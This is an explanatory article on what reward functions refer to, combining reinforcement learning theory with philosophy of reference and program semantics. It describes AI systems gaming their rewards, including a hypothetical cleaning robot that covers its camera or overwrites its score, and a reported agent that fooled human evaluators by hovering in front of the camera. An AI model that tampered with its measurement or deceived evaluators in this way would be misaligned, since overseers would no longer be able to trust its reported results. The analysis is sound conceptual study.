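# Whether reward functions refer to internal signals or intended outcomes

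## What the question asks, and the parts of a reward system

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to a state of the world, an observation or a piece of behaviour. Engineers write them for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number, and shifts towards whatever behaviour brought high numbers. They want the number to stand for something they care about, such as a clean office or working software. But the machine runs a computation that turns inputs into a number, and that computation can give the same number for a dirty office as for a clean one. This raises the question of whether a reward is about the outcome in the world, the number itself, or something in between. The question can concern what the designers intend, what the mathematical objective defines, or what the trained system ends up pursuing, and writers often conflate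 these.

### From a clean room to a number

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate how reward schemes fail. Suppose the robot's designers score it by camera, giving it a higher score when fewer messes appear in the image. The process starts with the room, which is clean or dirty. Light from the room reaches the camera, which stores an image. A program computes a score from the image. The learning algorithm receives that score as a number and uses it to adjust the policy, the learned rule by which the robot chooses its actions.

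The clean room is the intended outcome, the number that arrives is the reward signal, and the whole path from one to the other is the measurement channel. Philosophers call the outcome end of such a chain distal and the signal end proximal. Every item along the chain is a candidate for the referent of the reward, meaning the thing the reward stands for. Which one we pick matters little while all the items vary together, but any link can break, and then some items can change without the others.

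A mess behind a desk is out of the camera's view, and the robot could also throw a cloth over a mess it does not want to clean. DeepMind (2020) described a real case like this, in which an agent learning to grasp objects from human feedback fooled the evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object. The robot can also cap its own lens, so that the stored image no longer depends on the room. The scoring program may contain a bug, or, if it is a neural network, it may give absurdly high scores to certain strange images. The score must also be stored in hardware, where a capable enough robot could overwrite it.

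The last link, from number to policy, needs a closer look. In one of the simplest learning rules the system keeps a numerical preference H for each available action. After it takes action A and receives reward R, it makes the change

H(A) ← H(A) + α (R − R̄)(1 − π(A)),

where α is a step size, R̄ is the average of past rewards and π(A) is the current probability of choosing A. A reward above the average makes the action more likely, and one below the average makes it less likely. Raising every reward by 1,000 has no effect on what the system learns, because the average rises by the same amount. The room appears nowhere in the formula. The number acts on the policy only in the situations that training happened to include, so if the robot never met a kitchen in training, no reward has ever directly corrected what it does in one.

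### Reinforcement learning in brief

The theory divides time into steps. The state is the whole relevant situation at one step, including the mess behind the desk, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the robot. The robot takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward arrives. What the robot should maximise is the return, usually a discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

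The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards, from a given state under a given policy, written v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]. It is easy to confuse with the reward function, which scores only the present step. Many systems learn an estimate of the value function.

In this example, the robot's reward is 1 at every step at which the image shows no mess and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the image shows no mess from now on, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If cleaning takes five unrewarded steps, its return is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. Putting a cap on the lens produces a mess-free image immediately, so its return is the full 10, which makes it the better policy by the formal standard.

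In principle, a better reward function based on what the robot sees and does could fix this. Amodei and colleagues point out that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. Here, it would have to score the robot on what its whole record implies about the room, including the moment when the cap went on.

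### Where the agent ends

Textbooks place the reward computation in the environment, outside the agent. It has to be there because it defines the task. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of the environment, even if it is inside the robot's casing. By this rule, the motors, the camera and the scoring program are all outside the agent. The agent may still know exactly how the score is computed, because the boundary depends on what it controls rather than what it knows.

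This is a stipulation, and nothing physical enforces it on a robot with arms and access to its own circuits. Amodei and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective, because some sequences of actions would physically replace the objective function.

Another complaint, based on a comparison with animals, is about the word "reward". Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, and hold that all of an animal's reward signals come from the internal part. In psychology, a reward is an object or event, such as food, whereas neurons in the brain produce the reward signal. Singh and colleagues suggest that what reinforcement learning researchers call a reward would be better called a "reward signal". Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation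 and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the learning agent is one component of a robot and should not be confused with the whole robot. The "critic", which turns states into reward signals, corresponds to something in an animal's nervous system.

So Barto's critic is inside the animal but outside the learner. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, describes research that moves it further in. The agent evaluates reward within itself, using a function that an outer process of evolution has built and that the agent cannot modify in its lifetime. Mathewson sees merits in both approaches, since an external reward gives several agents a common standard for comparison, while an internal one means that the designer of an environment doesn't have to design rewards too. Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "agent". Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement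 Learning*, think the field has never properly modelled agents, and they list the agent's boundary among the concepts that a standard model could clarify.

The choice of boundary affects how we describe the capped lens. If the camera is part of the environment, capping it changes the environment, as mopping the floor does, but if the camera is part of the robot, the robot has blinded itself. Neither description settles what the reward refers to. The theory can't settle it either, because it takes the signal as given. Barto notes that a well-posed problem needs only some bounded function from states (or states and actions) to numbers.

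### Three questions about one reward

What the designers mean by the reward, what the formal objective ranks highest, and what the trained system pursues can all differ. Suppose the robot trained in a workshop where it couldn't cover the lens and all the dirt happened to be dark. Its designers want a clean office, but the objective they wrote ranks capping the lens above cleaning the office, 10 against 5.9. The robot has never capped a lens. It has learned to scrub dark patches on pale floors, so in an office with a black rug, it scrubs the rug.

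*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) makes a similar division, using the example of a robot that must move a mug quickly without breaking anything. The "ideal specification" is a hypothetical description of exactly what the designer wants. The "design specification" is the proxy given to the system, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The "revealed specification" is what the system is observed to do in use. This is close to what the system pursues but not the same, because different aims can produce the same behaviour. A robot that scrubs the rug might be trying to remove dark patches, or it might be trying to remove dirt but be bad at recognising it. Telling these cases apart requires tests in which the possible aims lead to different behaviour.

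The designers' meaning and the formal objective can differ even when the goal looks precise. DeepMind's champion Go program received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. But as Mathewson observes, people do not fully agree on what counts as a finished and won position, so the programmers adopted a rule set that gives every position a computable score. It agrees with most other rule sets except in rare cases. Nobody minds the small difference between winning at Go and winning under these rules, but the cleaning robot's formal objective differs from what its designers meant in a way that leaves the office dirty.

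Misspecification is any mismatch between what the written reward function scores highly and what its designers want. It can occur without any interference with the measurement. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded according to how much bleach it uses, because cleaning takes bleach. The robot pours the bleach down the drain, and the bleach meter remains accurate throughout. Reward tampering means changing the reward function, or the inputs it reads, instead of bringing about the intended outcome. Capping the lens and overwriting the score are both examples.

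Wireheading overlaps with tampering, and its definition varies. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which researchers put electrodes into rodents' brains to stimulate "reward" directly. Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, applies it to an agent that manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel stops measuring the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, so the lens cap counts as wireheading. Sweeping all the office rubbish into a locked storeroom arguably does not, since that rearranges a good part of the office itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a misspecified reward. In ordinary reward hacking the measurement works but captures the aim badly, whereas a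 wireheading agent interferes with the measurement. Amodei and colleagues use the word more strictly, for the physical replacement of the objective, and discuss the robot that closes its eyes separately, under goals that the agent can only partly observe. Armstrong's broader sense is more useful here because it covers a break anywhere along the measurement channel.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the general claim behind the practice of writing goals as numbers. Under this hypothesis, we can well think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal", a single number that arrives step by step.

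Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a preference ordering over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the ordering if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

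- Completeness: the ordering ranks any two options, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Because γ(t) is never negative, adding a step cannot reverse which continuation is better, though it can change how much the continuation counts.

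That restricts the cleaning robot's designers, who might want clean-looking images to count for nothing after the robot has touched the lens, until someone wipes it. A reward of this form can express that rule only if the observations record that the lens was touched. Abel and colleagues question the other axioms. Completeness excludes anyone who thinks happiness and justice can't be compared, and independence excludes some reasonable attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues would keep reward as one of several ways to express goals.

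The phrase "received scalar signal" doesn't specify who computes the number, and Bowling and colleagues separate two readings. With subjective goals, the signal is already in the agent's observations, or the agent can compute it from them. With objective goals, the signal comes from an outside observer, who may see things the agent does not. For example, two offices might differ only in a mess behind a desk that a robot never sees and that never affects what it does. Both offices produce the same history of images and actions, so no subjective goal can rank one above the other. An inspector who looks behind the desk can rank them and send the robot a number that reflects the difference.

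"Objective" is slightly too strong a word for this, though, because the formal set-up defines the designer's preferences over histories of the designer's own observations. A mess that the inspector misses doesn't affect the preference ordering, just as an unseen mess didn't for the robot. The grasping agent that hovered in front of the camera learned under a scheme of this kind, with feedback from human evaluators who judged what they could see.

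## A variable named temp: what names in a program refer to

A reward function is usually a few lines of code, and the people who write it choose names for its parts. A function named `room_is_clean` seems to be about a room. Philosophers of computer science disagree about whether names in programs ever refer to things like rooms, and their arguments mostly use examples simpler than reward functions.

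Take a program that simulates a room cooling overnight. It keeps a variable named `temp`, which starts at 20, and for each simulated hour it carries out the instruction

`temp := temp − 0.1 × (temp − 5)`

The machine computes the right-hand side of := and stores the result under the name on the left. The 5 is the outdoor temperature. After one hour, `temp` holds 18.5. The name might refer to the room's temperature, the memory location that holds 18.5, or the operation that stored it there. If the real room has cooled to 17 degrees by then, the program is wrong only if `temp` refers to the room's temperature.

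### Internalists and externalists

*Meaning and Reference in Programming Languages* (Angius, 2025) describes two camps. Internalists hold that a program manipulates symbols and concerns only the machine that runs it. To show that a program is correct, they need only prove, without reference to the outside world, that it meets its specification (a statement of what it has to do). Externalists hold that programs refer directly to things in the world, so a program can meet its specification and still be incorrect because the hardware is faulty or the surroundings don't respond as expected.

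*On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) collects cases on which internalists and externalists disagree. At one demonstration, a robot picked up a toy block and dropped it because the block was out of place, while the program kept running "perfectly". Only an internalist can say that the program worked. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, following a suggestion by Rey, imagined one computer simulating the Six Day War and another simulating a game of chess, with exactly the same internal steps. Whether they are running the same program depends on whether we judge by the steps or by the purposes, which differ.

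In Rescorla's example, two computers, one using base 10 and the other base 13, run the same code for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both receive "115" and "20", and both print "5". That is right in base 10, but in base 13 those numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Rescorla concludes that only the base-10 computer is executing the program for greatest common divisors. Rapaport replies that in a language such as Common Lisp, a setting determines which base the machine uses to read and print numbers. With the setting at 13, the same code would give the right answer. So some of what looks like an outside observer's interpretation can be a fact about the machine. The cooling program, though, has no such setting for `temp`, and nothing in it records that 18.5 is in Celsius or that it is the temperature of a room.

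### What an assignment means

A programming language has a semantics, a set of rules that gives each kind of instruction a meaning. Angius concentrates on operational semantics, which defines an instruction by the change it makes to the state of a machine. The rule for an assignment, an instruction that stores a value under a name, is roughly this:

if Val(E, s) = v, then ⟨a := E, s⟩ → Update[a, s, v]

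In words, if the expression `E` has the value `v` when the machine is in state `s`, then executing `a := E` produces a state identical to `s` except that `a` holds `v`. In the example, `s` is the state in which `temp` holds 20, `E` is the right-hand side of the instruction, and `v` is 18.5. The instruction's meaning is this update to the machine's state, which the rule defines without reference to any room.

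Other kinds of semantics describe the same update differently. Denotational semantics treats it as a mathematical function from states to states. Axiomatic semantics works backwards from a condition that must hold after the update. For `temp` to be at most 19 afterwards, 0.9 × `temp` + 0.5 must be at most 19 beforehand. Angius compares these descriptions to "the morning star" and "the evening star", two phrases that present the planet Venus in different ways. The logician Gottlob Frege called such a way of presenting something a sense, and held that an expression's sense determines what it refers to. If Frege's principle holds for programs, we should be able to work out what `temp` refers to from the semantics of the language alone.

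### Four theories of reference

According to the descriptivist theory of Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits a description that the speaker associates with it. The semantics of a programming language supplies something like a description, but it describes an abstract machine, an idealised device made of states and transitions. Many physical computers fit this description. The abstract machine may also have sequences of states that no physical computer ever goes through. So the description doesn't single out one computer, let alone a room.

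Saul Kripke had a more general objection to descriptivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) illustrates with the name "Feynman". Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when asking who he is. On the causal theory, which Kripke helped to develop, somebody first gives a thing its name, and later speakers borrow the name through a chain of conversations. Angius finds that this theory doesn't fit the semantics of programs either, because it ties each name to a single referent, while one program can run on many machines. The theory fits the work of programmers better, since typing the comment "air temperature in room 12" beside `temp` is much like giving a thing its name, and later programmers inherit that name. Angius accepts that a causal link can make a simulation refer to what it simulates, but denies that the link comes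 from the semantics of the language.

David Kaplan's theory covers words such as "I" and "here", whose referent depends on who is speaking and where. Each word has a fixed rule, its character, that determines the referent from the context. The semantics has no rule that takes the context of execution into account, and an assignment means the same on every machine. So `temp` does not work like "here" and pick out a place in the memory of whichever computer is running the program.

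That leaves the speaker's intentions, which the philosopher Paul Grice made central to meaning. Someone who says "she" in a crowded room refers to the person they have in mind. Angius thinks intention connects a program to a physical thing. Engineers who verify a program prove results about an abstract machine, then run the program on a real computer to check that those results aren't artefacts of the abstraction. On this view, the engineers' intention makes the abstract machine stand for that computer.

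Angius concludes that the semantics of a language, together with a developer's intention, can make the names in a program refer to the machine that executes it but to nothing beyond that machine. The developer can't also intend `temp` to refer to the temperature, Angius argues, because the semantics constrains the intention and relates programs only to the operations of a machine. Most of the argument depends on this step, which considers only the intention of someone verifying a program. The programmer who typed "room 12" had a different intention. Angius doesn't deny that a program can represent a temperature, only that the language's semantics makes it do so. The modest conclusion is that you can't learn what `temp` is for by reading the definition of a programming language.

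A speaker's intention can also conflict with what the speaker points at. Kaplan imagined a speaker who keeps a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on the wall behind a desk. Somebody swaps it for a picture of the American politician Spiro Agnew. Without looking, the speaker points back at it and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." Kaplan originally judged that the speaker had said something false about the picture of Agnew, but Alex Radulescu holds that "that" still refers to the picture of Carnap. Similarly, suppose that `temp` now takes its value from a sensor that the programmer believes is in room 12, but an electrician has put it in room 14. The programmer means `temp` to be the temperature of room 12, but it holds the temperature of room 14. The designers of a cleaning robot face the same risk, because they mean the office but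 the reward depends on wherever the camera points.

### Is a reward function a program of this kind?

Angius limits the conclusion to simulative programs, such as the one for the cooling room. Reactive programs, such as one that reads a sensor and switches a heater on and off, continuously interact with their surroundings. They need a different analysis because verifying them involves referring to quantities outside the machine.

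Whether a reward function counts as reactive depends on how much of the system we include. A function that scores a single image returns a number and stops, and a programmer can prove that it counts pixels correctly without considering rooms. During training, though, the score changes the policy, the policy moves the robot, and the robot's movements change the next image. This loop is reactive, and verifying that it rewards clean rooms requires looking at actual rooms.

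A Go program's board is stored in the same computer as its reward function, so a name that refers only to the machine's own operations still covers nearly everything the designers care about. For a robot in an office, Angius's argument doesn't settle whether names in the program refer to things in the room. A reliable correlation between the program and the room might link them. Other writers look to how people interpret a program and how its parts interact with the world.

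### Data structures, windows and mirrors

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982) that interpretation is part of what makes something a computer. He counts a calculator as a computer, but not a car, because we take the calculator's parts to stand for numbers and functions. Smith distinguishes a symbol's declarative import, which is what it stands for, from its procedural consequence, which is what the machine does with it. For example, an expression that sets a variable A to 2 and then adds A and 1 stands for the number three. The machine returns the numeral "3" and leaves A set to "2". Smith thinks a full account needs both aspects. But he accepts that one can specify everything the machine does without mentioning what the symbols stand for, and that the machine's behavior does not determine what they stand for.

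On this account, `temp` refers to a stored number and, through that number, to a temperature. Smith gives the similar example of a financial program whose terms stand for data structures, which in turn stand for people and money. The account is compatible with most of Angius's argument, which concerns only the relation between the name and the stored number.

Smith also notes that most programming languages provide no way to assert anything. A programmer can set x to 3 or ask whether x is 3, but can't state that x is 3. Similarly, when a reward function returns 1, the machine passes on a number without asserting that the room is clean, though people may then treat the number as a report.

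*How Many Realities Fit Into a Program?* (Speicher, Nonnen and Mügge, 2011) calls a program object a "window" if other parts of the program can act through it on the real thing it represents, and a "mirror" if it only records changes in that thing. In software that controls a real rocket, calling `Rocket.launch()` starts a launch, so the object is a window. In software that only keeps records, the object is a mirror. It has no launch method, and another part of the program writes the start time into it. Neither kind represents its subject perfectly. A launch can fail, for example, so the paper suggests the more careful name `RocketProxy.initiateLaunch()`.

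Suppose someone sets `temp` to 21 by hand. If `temp` is a heating system's target, the room warms up, but if it is a record of a sensor reading, the record is now wrong and the room stays cold. A cleaning robot's reward signal is normally a record too. Overwriting it with 1 doesn't clean the office, though the learning algorithm will respond as if the 1 had come from the camera.

Some names do not represent anything. Speicher and colleagues point out that a shout of "hey!" has a meaning without standing for an object. They describe a second, instrumental notion of meaning, in which a sign's meaning is the rule for its use. Developers understand `open` and `close` this way, since they expect certain operations to work only between the two. The variable name `reward` can have this kind of meaning too. Someone who knows reinforcement learning can tell from the name how the program will use the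 number, without knowing whether the number has anything to do with an office.

### Renaming the function

Here is a reward function for the cleaning robot. The camera produces 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

```
def room_is_clean(image):
    dark = 0
    for pixel in image:
        if pixel < 60:
            dark = dark + 1
    if dark < 200:
        return 1
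    return 0
```

The function counts the dark pixels and returns 1 if there are fewer than 200. These are some of the results it might give:

| Scene | Dark pixels | Score | Is the room clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pale floor | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| Muddy footprints | 900 | 0 | No |
| Clean floor with a black rug | 2,500 | 0 | Yes |
| White flour all over the floor | 30 | 1 | No |
| White cloth over the lens, dirty floor | 0 | 1 | No |

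Renaming `room_is_clean` to `f17` everywhere it occurs, and replacing `image`, `pixel` and `dark` with `a`, `b` and `c`, changes none of the scores in the table. The learning algorithm receives the same numbers and makes the same changes to the policy, so the robot trained with `f17` behaves exactly like the one trained with `room_is_clean`. However, the name might affect the behavior of a system that reads source code as text, such as a language model that can open the file.

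In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) recommended a test like this to AI researchers. He criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what you would like the program to do, instead of what it actually does. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes one of his examples, a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding. Another example, which appears in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, is a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is renamed G1073, the program holds only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

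The test concerns the evidence for what a name refers to. Someone who reads `room_is_clean` may assume that the code checks for cleanliness. If the variable is called `f17`, they have to look at the code, where they will find that it counts dark pixels. McDermott wrote that the researcher with the UNDERSTAND loop is begging the question "until proven innocent", so a name can be accurate if other evidence supports it.

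Renaming variables can't reveal what the designers meant, because it removes only the written trace of their meaning, and they still want a clean office. Names exist for people to read. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) gave 334 people programming scenarios and asked them to choose names. The median chance that two people would choose the same name was only 6.9% across 47 cases, but most people usually understood the name someone else had chosen. So names convey meaning between developers, even though the choice of words is partly arbitrary. The experiment doesn't show that the code matched the names, and McDermott worried that it might not.

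### Is "about" a hanging reference?

In a written discussion from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, Lang, Pope and Grietzer apply similar reasoning to rewards. Lang imagines training an agent to win a partly cooperative board game. The people it plays with cooperate only if it is nice to them, so it can't win by being nasty. Training therefore makes the agent nice, even though the reward is only for winning.

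Pope objects to that last clause. In Pope's view, the labels people attach to a reward function make no difference, and there is only a physical system that reinforces whatever leads to cooperative behaviour. To say the reward is "about" winning is to use "a hanging reference without basis in the actual computational behavior". If we rewarded winning and being nice instead of winning alone, exactly the same games would earn a reward, because every winner in this environment is already nice. We would have changed what the reward is "about" without changing how it functions. Pope adds that there is no sharp boundary between the reward function and the environment, since both help determine which behaviour gets reinforced.

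The example is weaker than the general claim, because its two rewards are different functions. R₁ rewards winning, and R₂ rewards winning and being nice. They agree on every game that can occur in Lang's environment, but if the agent moves to a table where threats also work, a player who wins by threats gets 1 from R₁ and 0 from R₂. R₂ also needs extra computation to check for niceness. Grietzer makes the related point that separating the reward from the environment is useful when researchers try different combinations of the two. Changing `room_is_clean` to `f17` is a clearer example, and Pope is right that the label has no influence on training there, because the two versions return the same output for every possible image in every environment.

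The reward can still be about something. Suppose an office scanner uses the same code as the cleaning robot's reward function, but under the name `page_is_blank`, to skip empty pages. Both programs receive an all-white image and return 1. The scanner's result is correct because the page is blank, while the robot's is an error because a cloth is covering the lens. The computation is identical, so the difference comes from what people built each program to do and how they use it.

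The philosopher Raymond Turner calls this kind of authority "correctness jurisdiction". On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* summarises, a description of a system is a specification if people change the system rather than the description when the two disagree. When the robot's designers find out about the cloth, they will rewrite the function, not their idea of a clean office.

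On the alternative view, a thing's function is whatever it is physically disposed to do. The encyclopedia gives the example of a phone app that is supposed to block calls from call centres. If the app starts blocking the owner's friends, this view implies that it has acquired a new function and nothing has gone wrong. The view also makes it hard to distinguish the phone's proper functions from side effects such as warming the owner's hand during a long call. Defining function by intention avoids both problems, but it leaves unclear whether the function is in the device or in somebody's mind. Turner wants to combine the two views, since a function needs both an implementation and people who want something from it.

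Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, rejects Turner's claim that programs must have purposes. His earlier paper distinguishes the instruction "do P" from the instruction "to achieve goal G, do P". A machine needs only the first. Rapaport once followed a teaching assistant's directions for filling in the cells of a spreadsheet, without knowing that this was a way to add two numbers, and the spreadsheet still added them. Knowing the goal helped Rapaport understand the task. Designers also need the goal in order to say that P was the wrong thing to do.

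The encyclopedia sets out a series of levels, from intention through specification, algorithm and program to machine code and execution, in which each level sets the standard for those below it. `f17` is correct by the specification "return 1 if fewer than 200 pixels are darker than 60", but the specification is wrong by the intention to have a clean office. Without that intention, there would be no standard by which to call the reward "misspecified". So the reward can be about a clean office in the sense that matters to its designers, even though that fact never enters the training run and affects the robot only when somebody notices an error and edits the code.

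This standard is only as definite as the designers' intention. If a floor is covered with white papers that someone is still sorting, `f17` returns 1. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers count such a floor as clean, and they may never have thought about it.

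## Thermostats, intruder alarms and barometers: reference as reliable tracking

A sensor could connect `temp` to a real room, though nothing in the cooling program's code does. If the sensor works, the stored number rises when the room warms and falls when it cools, so anyone who reads the number learns something about the room. On one view, an internal variable refers to an external one as long as the two reliably vary together. Stuart Armstrong developed a version of this view in response to an old argument about thermostats.

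### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK).

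McCarthy agrees that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a single thermostat to understand it. Doing so is more useful for describing thermostats in general, because their mechanisms differ more than the beliefs we would ascribe to them. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

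The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the "hunk of metal on the wall" has no beliefs in the sense that people do. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He argued that we talk about thermostats as if they perceived things because we extend our own purposes to our tools. McCarthy responded in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that it makes good sense to tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". He compared including thermostats among believers to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, since both are trivial cases that a general theory should cover.

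A candle near a thermostat changes the thermostat's internal variable while the temperature of the room stays about the same. The variable then fails to track the room's temperature, whether or not the thermostat has beliefs.

### Armstrong's definition

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong argues that this kind of error is the real basis for Searle's objection, because a thermostat's internal variable correlates poorly with temperature once we consider enough different situations. Armstrong therefore defines symbols relative to a set of environments E. An internal variable X is a symbol for an external variable x in E if and only if someone who knows X can predict x well in E.

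One way to measure this is by mutual information:

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

H(x) is the uncertainty about x before anyone looks at X, and H(x | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If x has two equally likely values, H(x) is 1 bit. Mutual information of 1 bit then means that looking at X removes all uncertainty about x, and 0 means that it removes none.

The set E is there because, in arguments about understanding, someone usually gives an example in which X matches x, and an opponent replies with a situation in which it doesn't. A thermostat's variable tracks the temperature almost perfectly in a laboratory, but in everyday life someone might leave its thermometer in the sun or replace the wire that carries the reading. The variable still matches the current in the wire, so Armstrong thinks it is better to describe the thermostat as measuring current. A person who wanted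 the right temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. A clever enough adversary could deceive the person too, but the right information might correct the person's mistake, whereas no information would correct the thermostat's.

Some questions about reference have no answer within a narrow E. Armstrong imagines a neural network that learns to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. Its output could equally well stand for "cat" or "black", because in training all the cats, and only the cats, are black. Only a white cat or a black dog could distinguish the two.

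### Five ways to detect an intruder

Armstrong later decided that detecting an intruder was a better example than measuring temperature. Here x is whether a person is in a greenhouse. An alarm on the door goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. A heat camera goes off when it detects something roughly the size and temperature of a human. A guard looks in from time to time. Armstrong adds a resourceful person who spends all their time and money on catching intruders, and a superintelligent robot that does the same.

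The figures below are invented. Each row covers 100 nights, and a person gets into the greenhouse on 50 of them. The first row covers ordinary nights, when intruders use the door, the wind blows it open on two of the nights without an intruder, and the guard misses one intruder. The second row is the same except that a bear climbs in through a broken pane every night. In the third row there is no bear, but the intruder sprays the camera lens with heat-blocking paint, climbs in through a window, and wears a disguise that fools the guard on five nights. Each cell gives the share of nights on which the detector was right, followed by the mutual information.

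| Nights | Door alarm | Heat camera | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% (0.88 bits) | 100% (1 bit) | 99% (0.93 bits) |
| Bear inside | 98% (0.88 bits) | 50% (0 bits) | 99% (0.93 bits) |
| Intruder avoiding detection | 48% (0.02 bits) | 50% (0 bits) | 95% (0.76 bits) |

With a bear inside, the camera goes off every night. Its alarm is correct half the time only because a person is inside half the time.

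An alarm can also be informative while always being wrong. Suppose an accomplice opens the door on every night when nobody climbs through the window. The alarm is now wrong every night, yet the mutual information is a full bit, because anyone who knew about the trick could assume the opposite of what the alarm indicated. Taken literally, Armstrong's definition would still make the alarm a symbol for an intruder. A signed measure of correlation would at least show that the alarm's meaning had flipped.

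How well the door alarm tracks intruders also depends on the mix of nights we count. If one night in a hundred is of the kind in the third row and the rest are ordinary, the alarm is right 97.5% of the time. If half the nights are of each kind, it is right 73% of the time. In both cases it matches the opening of the door every time. Armstrong concludes that if the alarm has a meaning, that meaning is much closer to the state of the door circuit than to the presence of a person.

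The more capable detectors work in many more environments, but not all in the same ones. A burglar disguised as a table might get past the guard and still set off the camera. Even the robot would fail in some very contrived environments, so no symbol tracks its object perfectly. Sometimes the external variable x is itself unclear. If a burglar has one arm through the window, it isn't obvious whether there is a person in the greenhouse. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, says that we should check whether x is well defined in an environment before we judge that a detector got it wrong there. Armstrong therefore asks what a symbol is connected to, and in which contexts, rather than whether it is connected to the world.

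On this account, the output of `room_is_clean` tracks cleanliness in a workshop where all the dirt is dark and the floor is pale. In an office with black rugs and spilled flour, it tracks only the darkness of the image. But the designers of a reward can't simply choose E, because the robot's own actions help determine what the camera sees. If the robot discovers that covering the lens brings a high score, training will make covered lenses common, even if they were too rare to matter when the designers tested the reward.

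### The distality problem

Even in a fixed set of environments, a variable usually tracks many things. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it warms. The bend depends on the temperature of the strip, which depends on the air beside it, which depends on the room. On an ordinary day you could predict any of these temperatures from the bend, so by Armstrong's definition the bend is a symbol for all of them.

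Philosophers of mind call this the distality problem. Schulte (2018) writes in *Perceiving the World Outside* that perception represents external objects, "not light waves or retinal images". A theory of representation has to explain why.

An obvious change is to require that X predict x better than it predicts anything else. The philosopher Chris Eliasmith, for example, holds that, of the things causally related to a neural response, the response represents the one it has the highest statistical dependence with. Artiga and Sebastián object in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that this picks out causes too close to the response. A brain area that responds to faces will normally depend more strongly on activity earlier in the visual system than on faces, so the theory would imply that the area represents that activity instead of faces.

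Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that this happens under quite general conditions. Let X be "the room is cold", C "the air beside the strip is cold" and B "the thermostat calls for heat". Suppose that the room affects the thermostat only through the air beside the strip, so that once we know C, knowing X tells us nothing more about B. Then

P(B | X) − P(B) = [P(B | C) − P(B)] × [P(C | X) − P(C)] / [1 − P(C)]

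The last factor is below 1 unless a cold room guarantees cold air beside the strip. So X raises the probability of B by less than C does. For example, suppose the air beside the strip is cold half the time overall, and 90% of the time when the room is cold. The thermostat calls for heat 98% of the time when that air is cold and 2% of the time otherwise. It therefore calls for heat 88.4% of the time when the room is cold, so its signal matches the nearby air better than it matches the room. Roche and Sober get the same result for the standard measure of correlation and for a theory based on mutual information.

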